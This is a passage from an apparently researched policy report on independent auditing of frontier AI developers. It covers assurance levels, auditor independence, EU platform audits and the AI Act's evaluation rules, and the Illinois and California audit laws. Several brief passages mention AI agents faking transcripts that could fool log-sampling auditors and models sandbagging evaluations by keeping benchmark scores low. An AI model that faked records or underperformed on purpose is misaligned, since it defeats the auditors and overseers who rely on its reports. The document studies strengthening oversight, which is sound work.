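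| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The whole company, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by several teams | Nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | The conclusion holds even against well-funded cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, though they acknowledge that people in some other fields would not call work at this level an audit.

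They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. METR's later work at Anthropic had some features of an AAL-2 audit but fell well short of one, because it studied the pace of research rather than whether the company's safety measures worked.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that an attacker who steals one employee's login cannot copy the weights of its best model.

**At AAL-1**, the auditor could read the security policy and interview the people responsible for it. If the policy requires two people to approve any export of the weights, the auditor could report that the written controls would block this attack if staff followed them. But the auditor wouldn't know whether engineers skip the second approval when in a hurry.

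**At AAL-2**, security specialists could test the controls. They might borrow 20 randomly chosen employee accounts from the developer and find that none can export the weights. That is direct evidence, but if five of the company's 1,000 accounts could export them, a random sample of 20 would miss all five about 90% of the time. The specialists should instead start with the accounts that have the broadest permissions. Even then, they would rely on the developer to tell them where all the copies of the weights are.

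**At AAL-3**, auditors could check every account and search for undeclared copies wherever they liked. They would also monitor permissions continuously, so they could report that no single login had been able to export the weights from any known system since monitoring began. Even then, the report would be reliable only if nobody had tampered with the monitoring.

**At AAL-4**, several independent teams would test that assumption. They could inspect the hardware, arrive unannounced and try to defeat the monitoring. If those attempts failed, the auditors could say that one stolen login would not expose the weights, even if the company had tried to deceive the auditors. They could still be wrong if the hardware had an unknown flaw. The statement also covers only one stolen login, so it would not rule out theft by two employees working together.

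The levels work well for this claim because deeper access rules out more of the ways it could be false. They work less well for the biological-weapons claim. An auditor with complete access to an honest company could still fail to draw out what its model can do, as the blue team did in the sandbagging game even though it had the weights. A reader could easily take "AAL-3" to mean near-certainty about the model, when it mostly means confidence that the company isn't hiding anything. Audit reports should probably state separately how much effort went into eliciting the model's capabilities.

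The levels also cover deception by companies more fully than deception by models. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought models were at least a few months away from very sophisticated scheming to undermine audits. But the transcripts that OpenAI's agents faked in July could already have fooled an AAL-2 auditor who relied on sampled logs.

### What the higher levels still require

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. They suggest that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments begin soon, but call both dates uncertain. AAL-4 is meant for cases as demanding as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

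**Completeness.** An auditor has to be confident that nothing important is missing from the evidence, which is hard when someone could carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick. One remedy is to pay whistleblowers who reveal hidden models or computing power. Another is *proof of training*, technical evidence that a declared training run produced a particular model. Combined with records of all computing use, this would limit the size of any undeclared model.

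An audit's conclusion may not stay true for long, because a company can turn off a safeguard in seconds. To monitor continuously, auditors could work inside the company permanently or use a *data diode*, a device that lets information travel in only one direction. It could report that a data center was still running the audited model without giving outsiders a way in.

The information auditors need most is often what companies most want to keep confidential. Companies could divide their secrets among several auditors, or an AI system could summarize documents without revealing sensitive details. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried using software called PySyft to evaluate AI systems on secure hardware, but so far only with small systems that customers do not use.

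These problems make late 2027 look optimistic for AAL-4. Even a working data diode would not solve the first, because it would cover only the data centers that auditors know about.

### Who would pay and supervise the auditors

The proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit. Specialists who had recently left that company could still do narrow technical work under supervision, which is a sensible compromise when so few people are qualified.

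Auditing firms would also avoid depending on any one client for much of their income. Other professions often cap any one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord, all paying equal fees, would get about 17% from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues recognize that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors may need clients outside frontier AI.

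They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. The money could come from insurers, business customers, an industry levy or a pool run by a regulator, but they don't recommend one over the others. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers contribute to a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* proposes a clearinghouse that would combine funding with accreditation. The New York car inspections suggest that any such fund should also assign the auditors.

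An oversight body modeled on the PCAOB would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint its board members so that no single government could control it. The recent upheaval at the PCAOB makes this safeguard look worthwhile.

The proposal relies first on customers, investors and insurers to encourage developers to accept audits. Governments could add pressure by requiring audits of the AI they buy for health care and defense. These pressures would not have much effect on a developer that sells little or nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence. Brundage and colleagues therefore also discuss legal mandates, but they warn against giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits.

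AVERI has its own conflicts of interest to manage. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists funders including Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company. Some current and former employees of frontier developers have also donated, but no current executives have. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models.

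Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding, and that AVERI does not mainly intend to conduct audits itself. The second point is more reassuring, because a donor who gives 30% of a small institute's budget can still have a lot of influence. AVERI has less reason to please a particular developer than a working auditor does, but some of its funders stand to gain if audits become common, so its views on how much auditing the industry needs deserve close scrutiny.

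### A standard that evaluators can adopt now

METR, Transluce, AVERI, SecureBio and four other organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its more modest AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, and evaluators can adopt it without waiting for a law. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard", and AVERI wants to develop a stricter one.

SecureBio says that, in applying AEF-1, it asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters and states in its public report if its access was inadequate. Some developers cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. Developers may ask it to remove confidential information but not unfavorable findings. SecureBio also goes beyond the standard by keeping some test tasks to itself. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the secret ones, it may have been trained on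 the shared tasks.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in the standard's rules on conflicts of interest. The standard's checklist asks whether evaluators "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, which misses anyone who left last month or is negotiating a job. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company's research speed, yet METR could still answer "No". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

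AEF-1 also forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now evaluates OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prohibit the evaluation. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

The standard does have a general requirement that evaluators disclose relevant conflicts, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure. But a general requirement lets evaluators decide for themselves what is relevant. Asking them about recent jobs and pending offers would fix much of this problem with almost no extra effort.

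His objection about future access is harder to fix, because a disclosure form can't make an evaluator less dependent on being invited back. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unfavorable finding. It also asks that evaluators get the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. It would exclude evaluators that do other significant business with the developer, which would probably rule out Accenture at Anthropic.

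More than 100 people signed the letter, including Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt. Two months later, Transluce accepted much narrower access for its pilot at OpenAI. An evaluator that insisted on the letter's terms might have got no access. Evaluators could improve their position by refusing weaker terms together, but a developer could still use an evaluator who had not signed.

### Compliance reviews and insurance

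A developer could start with a smaller audit of whether it complies with its own safety framework. In 2025 Aidan Homewood and colleagues, several of them at the research institute GovAI, outlined minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of this audit. For example, a reviewer could check that the required tests for one model were completed before the release decision and that the right people approved the release.

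Developers could commission such a review now, but the result depends heavily on what they promise in their frameworks. Brundage and colleagues observe that many frameworks set a very high bar for unacceptable risk and that companies often describe their safeguards vaguely. They therefore want auditors to judge companies against industry best practices as well as the companies' own promises. A compliance review could at least show which promises are too vague to check.

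Insurance could give developers a financial reason to accept stricter audits. The AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's funders, has created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Brundage and colleagues cite the company's work as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Like the fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories, an AI insurer has a reason to want accurate audits. But until claims arrive, an insurer that sells policies to everyone who passes also has a reason to keep the audit easy.

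Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work mainly for the everyday risks of using AI, not for the much less certain risks of developing frontier models. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm altogether.

### How much outside assessment is enough

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, takes a narrower view. It supports third-party assessment "in appropriate contexts" as a complement to companies' internal safety work. Outsiders can confirm a company's findings, provide an independent view or supply expertise that the company lacks. How much outside assessment a developer needs would depend on factors such as how close its model is to a dangerous level of ability and which experts it already employs.

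This approach would save scarce assessors from examining every minor update. But it lets the developer decide when to bring in an outsider, and a company with many experts of its own could conclude that it rarely needs one. Customers and governments would then have to rely on the company's account of what its experts found, even if those experts are excellent.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, focuses more on the risk of bad audits than on the risk of too many. It warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people." For example, a 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

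The warning also applies to the assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues list evidence that developers can use in court as one benefit of audits. A company could go through a few weeks of AAL-1 testing on one system and then cite the audit after a different system caused harm. The label would prevent this only if judges and customers knew that AAL-1 means the auditor took most of the company's statements at face value. Auditors could make this clear in the first line of the report.

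## Europe's audits of online platforms and external evaluation of AI models

Since 2023, the European Union has required the largest online platforms to hire an independent auditor every year. These auditors have a legal right of access that auditors of frontier AI mostly lack, and the platforms must publish the audit reports. For frontier AI, the EU chose a lighter, voluntary code under which developers have outsiders test their models, backed by the European Commission's power to test the models itself. The platform audits are good evidence of how private auditors behave when a public authority backs them.

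### How the platform audits work

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets special rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must identify and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as illegal content, harm to children and damage to elections. The Commission can fine those that fail to do so up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

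Under Article 37 of the act, an auditor checks each year how the platform handles systemic risks and whether it meets dozens of narrower duties, such as telling users why it removed a post. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. According to Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026), the auditor must not have done non-audit work for the platform in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. It can audit the same platform for ten years in a row, while Gujarat allowed its factory auditors only three years. The act creates no body to approve auditors in advance, as governments approve notified bodies, or to inspect their work afterward.

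The access rules are much stronger. A platform must give the auditor the data, documents, IT systems, testing environments, staff and premises it needs, including those of subcontractors. The platform may not interfere with the auditor's choice of samples, and confidentiality may not hinder the audit.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion on the platform's compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor must have reasonable assurance, as in financial auditing. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It can reject them if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply.

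### Why nearly every platform fails

The accounting firm KPMG compared the first two rounds in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 | 19 |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
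| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

In an earlier article, KPMG counted 18 negative opinions in the first round instead of 16. On either count, readers learn very little from the overall opinion, because one small failure has the same effect on it as 20 serious ones. If a platform had a 6% chance of failing each of 75 duties, and the failures were independent, it would avoid a negative opinion only about once in 100 audits. Real failures cluster, so a few platforms are more likely to avoid one. In the second round, Snapchat and the adult site Stripchat had no negative conclusions.

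The conclusions on individual duties are more informative but hard to compare across platforms or years. Wikipedia passed all 77 duties that applied to it in the first round, then had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second. KPMG's way of counting may exaggerate the change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article. Even so, readers can't easily tell whether Wikipedia's compliance worsened or its auditor became stricter.

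EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, so this market began about as concentrated as financial auditing. KPMG's benchmark therefore covers its own work and that of its competitors. Zornetta found that most of the first reports relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents and showed little sign of independent testing.

### What auditors do without a benchmark

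The auditors' findings were clearest on things they could count. At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, Deloitte applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers than the published transparency report. At Booking.com, Deloitte found errors in the reported number of government orders about illegal or unsafe products, and it could not reach a conclusion on 30 of the 80 duties that applied to the company. LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems behind its transparency report, so the auditor could not verify the figures.

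The duty platforms failed most often in the second round was also a concrete one. They must promptly tell people what they decided about a report of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. KPMG found that 43% of the audits gave a negative conclusion on this duty.

The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks are much vaguer. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 of the first reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedures. They asked whether the platform had a documented process, had matched each risk with a countermeasure and had its paperwork in order. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. Three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

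The Commission left methods and benchmarks open so that good practices could develop. Large audit firms objected that this would make the results hard to compare and could undermine their independence. In practice, the platforms often set the standard themselves. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) lists "developing benchmarks, as needed" among X's own responsibilities. A platform can therefore choose a standard that is easy to meet, like the developer that promises to ask its model ten easy biology questions, but the law requires reasonable assurance that the platform met the standard.

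A regulator can fix some of this by writing the benchmark later. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online, and most companies now compare their practices with them, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). But in the third round of reports, which platforms are still publishing, Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but only the Commission can punish the failure.

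### When the auditor and the Commission examined the same platform

The best check on these auditors comes from X, because the Commission later reached its own findings about the company. FTI audited X in 2024, while the Commission was investigating it. In its *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI reported that X had not properly assessed the risks of its recommendation systems or shown that its safeguards worked. FTI also reported that X seemed to enforce its rules differently for accounts with many followers, and that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege had reduced the evidence FTI could collect in some areas.

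X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO for the next audit. BDO declined to reach a conclusion on the ten duties under investigation. It assessed only the design of X's procedures for another 14 duties, because X reported no relevant events during the year. BDO rated the remaining 51 "positive" or "positive with comments".

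In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, described by Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, and in SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The three sets of findings compare as follows:

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving users through design | X lacked sufficient controls | No conclusion | Breach: the paid blue checkmark deceived users |
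| Keeping a public archive of ads | X complied, though the archive might be impractical to use | No conclusion | Breach: the archive was not transparent or reliable enough |
| Giving researchers access to public data | X complied, according to Zornetta | No conclusion | Breach |

If the Commission is right, FTI, the toughest auditor of the first round, still missed two of the three breaches. The ad archive is an example of how this can happen. FTI found that the archive contained the required information and suggested making it easier to search, while the Commission asked whether outsiders could use it in practice to study ads. FTI's approach was closer to a compliance audit and the Commission's to an adequacy assessment. Readers could at least compare FTI's answers with the Commission's later decision, whereas BDO's report gave them nothing to compare.

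BDO was following the advice of the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group says auditors should often withhold a conclusion when the Commission is investigating compliance with the same duty, because the Commission may have relevant evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks the auditors also fear professional or legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The group's stated reason is weak, because an auditor can always state what evidence it had and limit its conclusion to that.

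As a result, auditors say least about the companies under the most suspicion. In the first round, they reached no conclusion on the main systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failures in those duties (Corder 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*), which AliExpress called disproportionate. The Commission found that the company had underestimated the amount of illegal goods on its site because it relied on a single measure that covered only part of its moderation (Ernicke, *Digital Services Act*). KPMG had a legal right to AliExpress's internal data when it audited the company in the first round. An auditor with that access could probably have discovered what the measure left out about 20 months before the public learned of it from the fine.

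X's choice of a more cautious auditor also fits the evidence from Gujarat and New York. The DSA's independence rules don't stop a platform from dropping an auditor it dislikes. The Commission could assign auditors, or require a platform that changes auditors to explain why and let the old auditor reply in public.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several US laws and bills. In July 2025 the Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

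More than two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety and security chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a signatory must have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management, and the signatory does not control its conclusions. It is qualified if it has expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security.

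The definition of independence is demanding, but the Code lets the developer choose the evaluator and judge whether it is independent. Developers are therefore unlikely to interpret the definition strictly unless the Commission requires it.

The developer must provide enough access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. One person working eight-hour days for 20 days would have 160 hours, the same total that the whole blue team had in the first phase of the sandbagging game, when it recommended the wrong model. A larger team would have more hours, but the Code's suggestion doesn't specify team size.

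After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow basic rules on safety and disclosure.

A signatory can skip the external evaluation in two cases:

- **The model is similarly safe or safer than an earlier one.** The earlier model must have gone through the full risk assessment. The new one must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk.
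- **The developer can't find a qualified evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception saves scarce evaluators from retesting minor variants. But it relies on benchmark scores, which a sandbagging model could keep low, and on the developer's own knowledge of what has changed.

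The second exception is realistic, since few organizations can do this work, but it could reward developers for offering bad terms. If a developer barred evaluators from publishing anything about its unreleased models and every qualified group refused, it could say that it had searched and found nobody. The Code would still require the developer to justify the missing evaluation in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office could ask to see the terms the developer offered, and should treat unreasonable ones as a failure to search.

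The Code requires evaluations but does not require an outside compliance audit of the whole company. Developers also define the levels of risk they consider acceptable, much as platforms set their own benchmarks under the DSA. The AI Office is mainly responsible for checking whether those levels are strict enough.

### The Commission's power to test models itself

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to check whether the developer is complying with the law. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists.

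The Commission can appoint outside experts to test models on its behalf. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of every AI developer, not just the one they are examining. The Commission can demand access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules also apply to developers that never signed the Code, including Meta, if they offer their models in the EU.

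The experts work for the Commission, so the developer can't replace them with more agreeable ones, and they don't need its invitation to get access. Private evaluators can't secure either protection alone. Finding the experts will be harder, because a rule excluding everyone who has worked for or with developers might leave the Commission with people without inside experience of the subject.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but not these powers.

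Article 92 has been enforceable for only four months, which is too short to judge it, but the DSA suggests that the process could be slow. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. By January 2026 it had opened 15 DSA investigations and fined one company, according to KPMG, though larger fines for Temu and AliExpress followed within months. An AI developer might release several new models during a two-year investigation. The Commission would need to use Article 92 early, while a model is still in use, and publish its findings before settling every legal question.

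The AI Office should also tell private evaluators to keep reporting while it investigates. This should be easier for AI evaluators than for platform auditors, because an evaluator can report that a model completed seven of ten dangerous tasks without deciding whether the developer broke the law. If evaluators stopped reporting whenever the AI Office opened a case, Europe would lose outside evidence about a model just when officials had begun to worry about it.

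OpenAI will soon face both systems. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, so OpenAI will have to hire an Article 37 auditor. That auditor will have a legal right of access to the relevant data, staff and testing environments, whereas Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any access beyond what the two have agreed. But the audit will cover ChatGPT's duties under the DSA, such as assessing risks to children, public health and public security. It won't be a general inspection of OpenAI's unreleased models or of how it protects their weights.

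Nobody has settled what a good assessment of a chatbot's systemic risks looks like, so the first audit of ChatGPT will also face the problem that weakened the first platform audits. The Commission eventually published a benchmark for protecting children, and unless it publishes one for chatbots before the auditor starts, OpenAI will probably write its own.

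## The Illinois audit mandate and California's approval of auditors

Illinois will also let developers set much of the standard for their own audits. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Illinois was the first state to do this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In September, California created two kinds of official status for AI auditors but did not require any developer to hire one.

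The Illinois Senate voted 52–5 for SB 315 and the House voted 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California legislation, *SB 813* (2026).

### Who needs an audit and who can do it

Illinois's SB 315, now called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test exempts a developer that sells little or nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, however capable its models are. A company that builds equally capable models with less computing power is also exempt.

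The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer can instead follow a federal law that Illinois recognizes as equivalent, if one exists by then.

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, for example, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic but could audit OpenAI.

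The developer still chooses and pays its auditor and can pick a different one each year, so it is as free to drop a strict auditor as Gujarat's factories were. The act does not limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, or expressly ban the auditor from consulting for that client. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest that the people who did the audit have.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. Transluce has no such right at OpenAI. But the act does not expressly give the auditor access to the model, or to staff, premises or computer systems, which Europe's platform auditors can demand. A developer can also make the auditor read documents on site and restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are reasonable for model weights,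 but if a developer applied them to everything, the auditor would have little evidence to defend its conclusions later. Auditors of US-listed companies, by contrast, must keep their working papers for seven years.

### What the Illinois audit covers

The audit checks compliance with Section 10 of the act. Under that section, a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, release a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explains any material deviations.

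The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them real power. This may be the most useful part of the audit. Carl Bass of Arthur Andersen had an oversight role at Enron until Enron asked for his removal, and the auditor could look for similar cases at a developer.

The audit does not directly cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether staff followed those procedures.

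The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough. The developer sets its own risk thresholds and tests, so if it promises only easy tests and runs them, the auditor can report compliance. The auditor's recommendations only have to address how the developer ensures compliance. Anthropic has proposed rules that would go further, under which an outside evaluator would publish whether it disagreed with a developer's main claims about risk.

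Section 10 could push Illinois auditors in that direction because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer claimed that its model cannot give expert help with a biological weapon, an auditor checking compliance would have to ask whether the claim is misleading. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor would probably not need to establish what the model can do. It could compare the claim with the company's own test results, much as METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report.

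### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are an established set of rules for auditing financial statements, but frontier AI has no equivalent. The act doesn't define the phrase or assign anyone to define it.

Auditors could borrow methods from accountants, who have *attestation standards* for reporting on subjects other than financial statements. These standards cover matters such as planning, evidence and independence. They would help an auditor decide how many release decisions to sample or when to doubt a manager's explanation, but not how long a team should try to elicit a dangerous ability before giving up.

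The AI field has so far produced little guidance for these audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework the only generally recognized framework of its kind, but it is voluntary and covers managing risks, not auditing. AEF-1 is closer to what Illinois needs, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. The law firm Cooley points out that these audits involve complex judgments about catastrophic risk and whether safeguards work.

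The phrase "generally accepted" can have a fairly clear meaning when an auditor checks whether the right people approved a release, but almost none when the auditor examines a test of biological knowledge. The first few auditors will probably set the standard through their own practice. The attorney general could challenge a shallow audit by arguing that it did not meet the act's requirements. A court would then have to decide what is "generally accepted" in a field with only a handful of practitioners.

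### Redactions and fines

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

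State officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version, although the attorney general could probably obtain the rest in a lawsuit. An Illinois developer with good reasons for its redactions could legally remove as much as Anthropic did from METR's assessment, leaving the state unable to follow the auditor's reasoning.

The emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file basic details about itself, but only the attorney general can seek fines for violations of the safety and audit rules. Those fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, making misleading statements and failing to follow one's own framework. For any covered company, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, while the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% for refusing access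 to a model. Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost about $1 million, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough one. A developer can also release its model despite a bad report.

The act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it doesn't change their existing rights. Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in lawsuits and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in audits. X's claims of privilege reduced the evidence its platform auditor could collect. The Illinois act does not address whether a developer can withhold documents from its auditor by claiming privilege.

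Illinois created no body to approve auditors or inspect their work, and the act contains no penalty for an auditor who does a poor job.

### How California approves auditors

California enacted two laws on September 9, 2026. The first, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets auditors apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as independent verification organizations (IVOs). By January 1, 2028, the agency must have application rules, selection criteria and procedures for suspending IVOs. The law sets no date for the first designation.

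Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency has to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses in its operations and management. An IVO can charge those companies market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. When deciding whether to suspend an IVO, the agency must consider problems such as misleading reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

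These criteria concern an auditor's ability to judge risk, so they could eventually show who is qualified to assess adequacy. The second law deals with compliance. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

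Registration mostly involves filing information. An auditor lists its accreditations, names the standards it uses and describes its services in no more than 500 words. The law does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registering it, and the registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules for registered auditors are stricter than those in Illinois:

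- They may not audit anything they materially helped to design or run.
- They may not assign anyone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the previous 12 months.
- Nobody on the audit may seek, discuss or accept a job with the company while working on it.
- The report must describe gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had.
- Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least 10 years.

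If METR's assessment had been a covered audit, the rule on job offers would have barred the METR employee who was talking to Anthropic about a job. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped that ban, so an auditor can start negotiating a job the day after the audit ends.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Large accounting firms will therefore need to change the least, even though specialists such as METR and Apollo have more experience with frontier models.

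The agency can investigate other auditors when someone reports a violation. After giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem, it can remove the auditor from the registry. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. The law does not provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's. Auditors don't have to give their reports to anyone but the client, so outsiders will rarely know enough to complain. The most useful complaints will probably come from auditors' employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

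In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small nonprofit.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor or gives an auditor a right of access. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer can choose not to hire an IVO, or can hire one and show it very little.

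### How SB 813 lost its safe harbor

Under McNerney's SB 813, as amended by late March 2025, AI developers could seek certification for their models and applications from private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" designated by the attorney general. If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use what the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield" as a defense to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

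Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers. It estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. It was therefore proposing a market in which it expected to have few competitors, though that doesn't make the plan a bad one.

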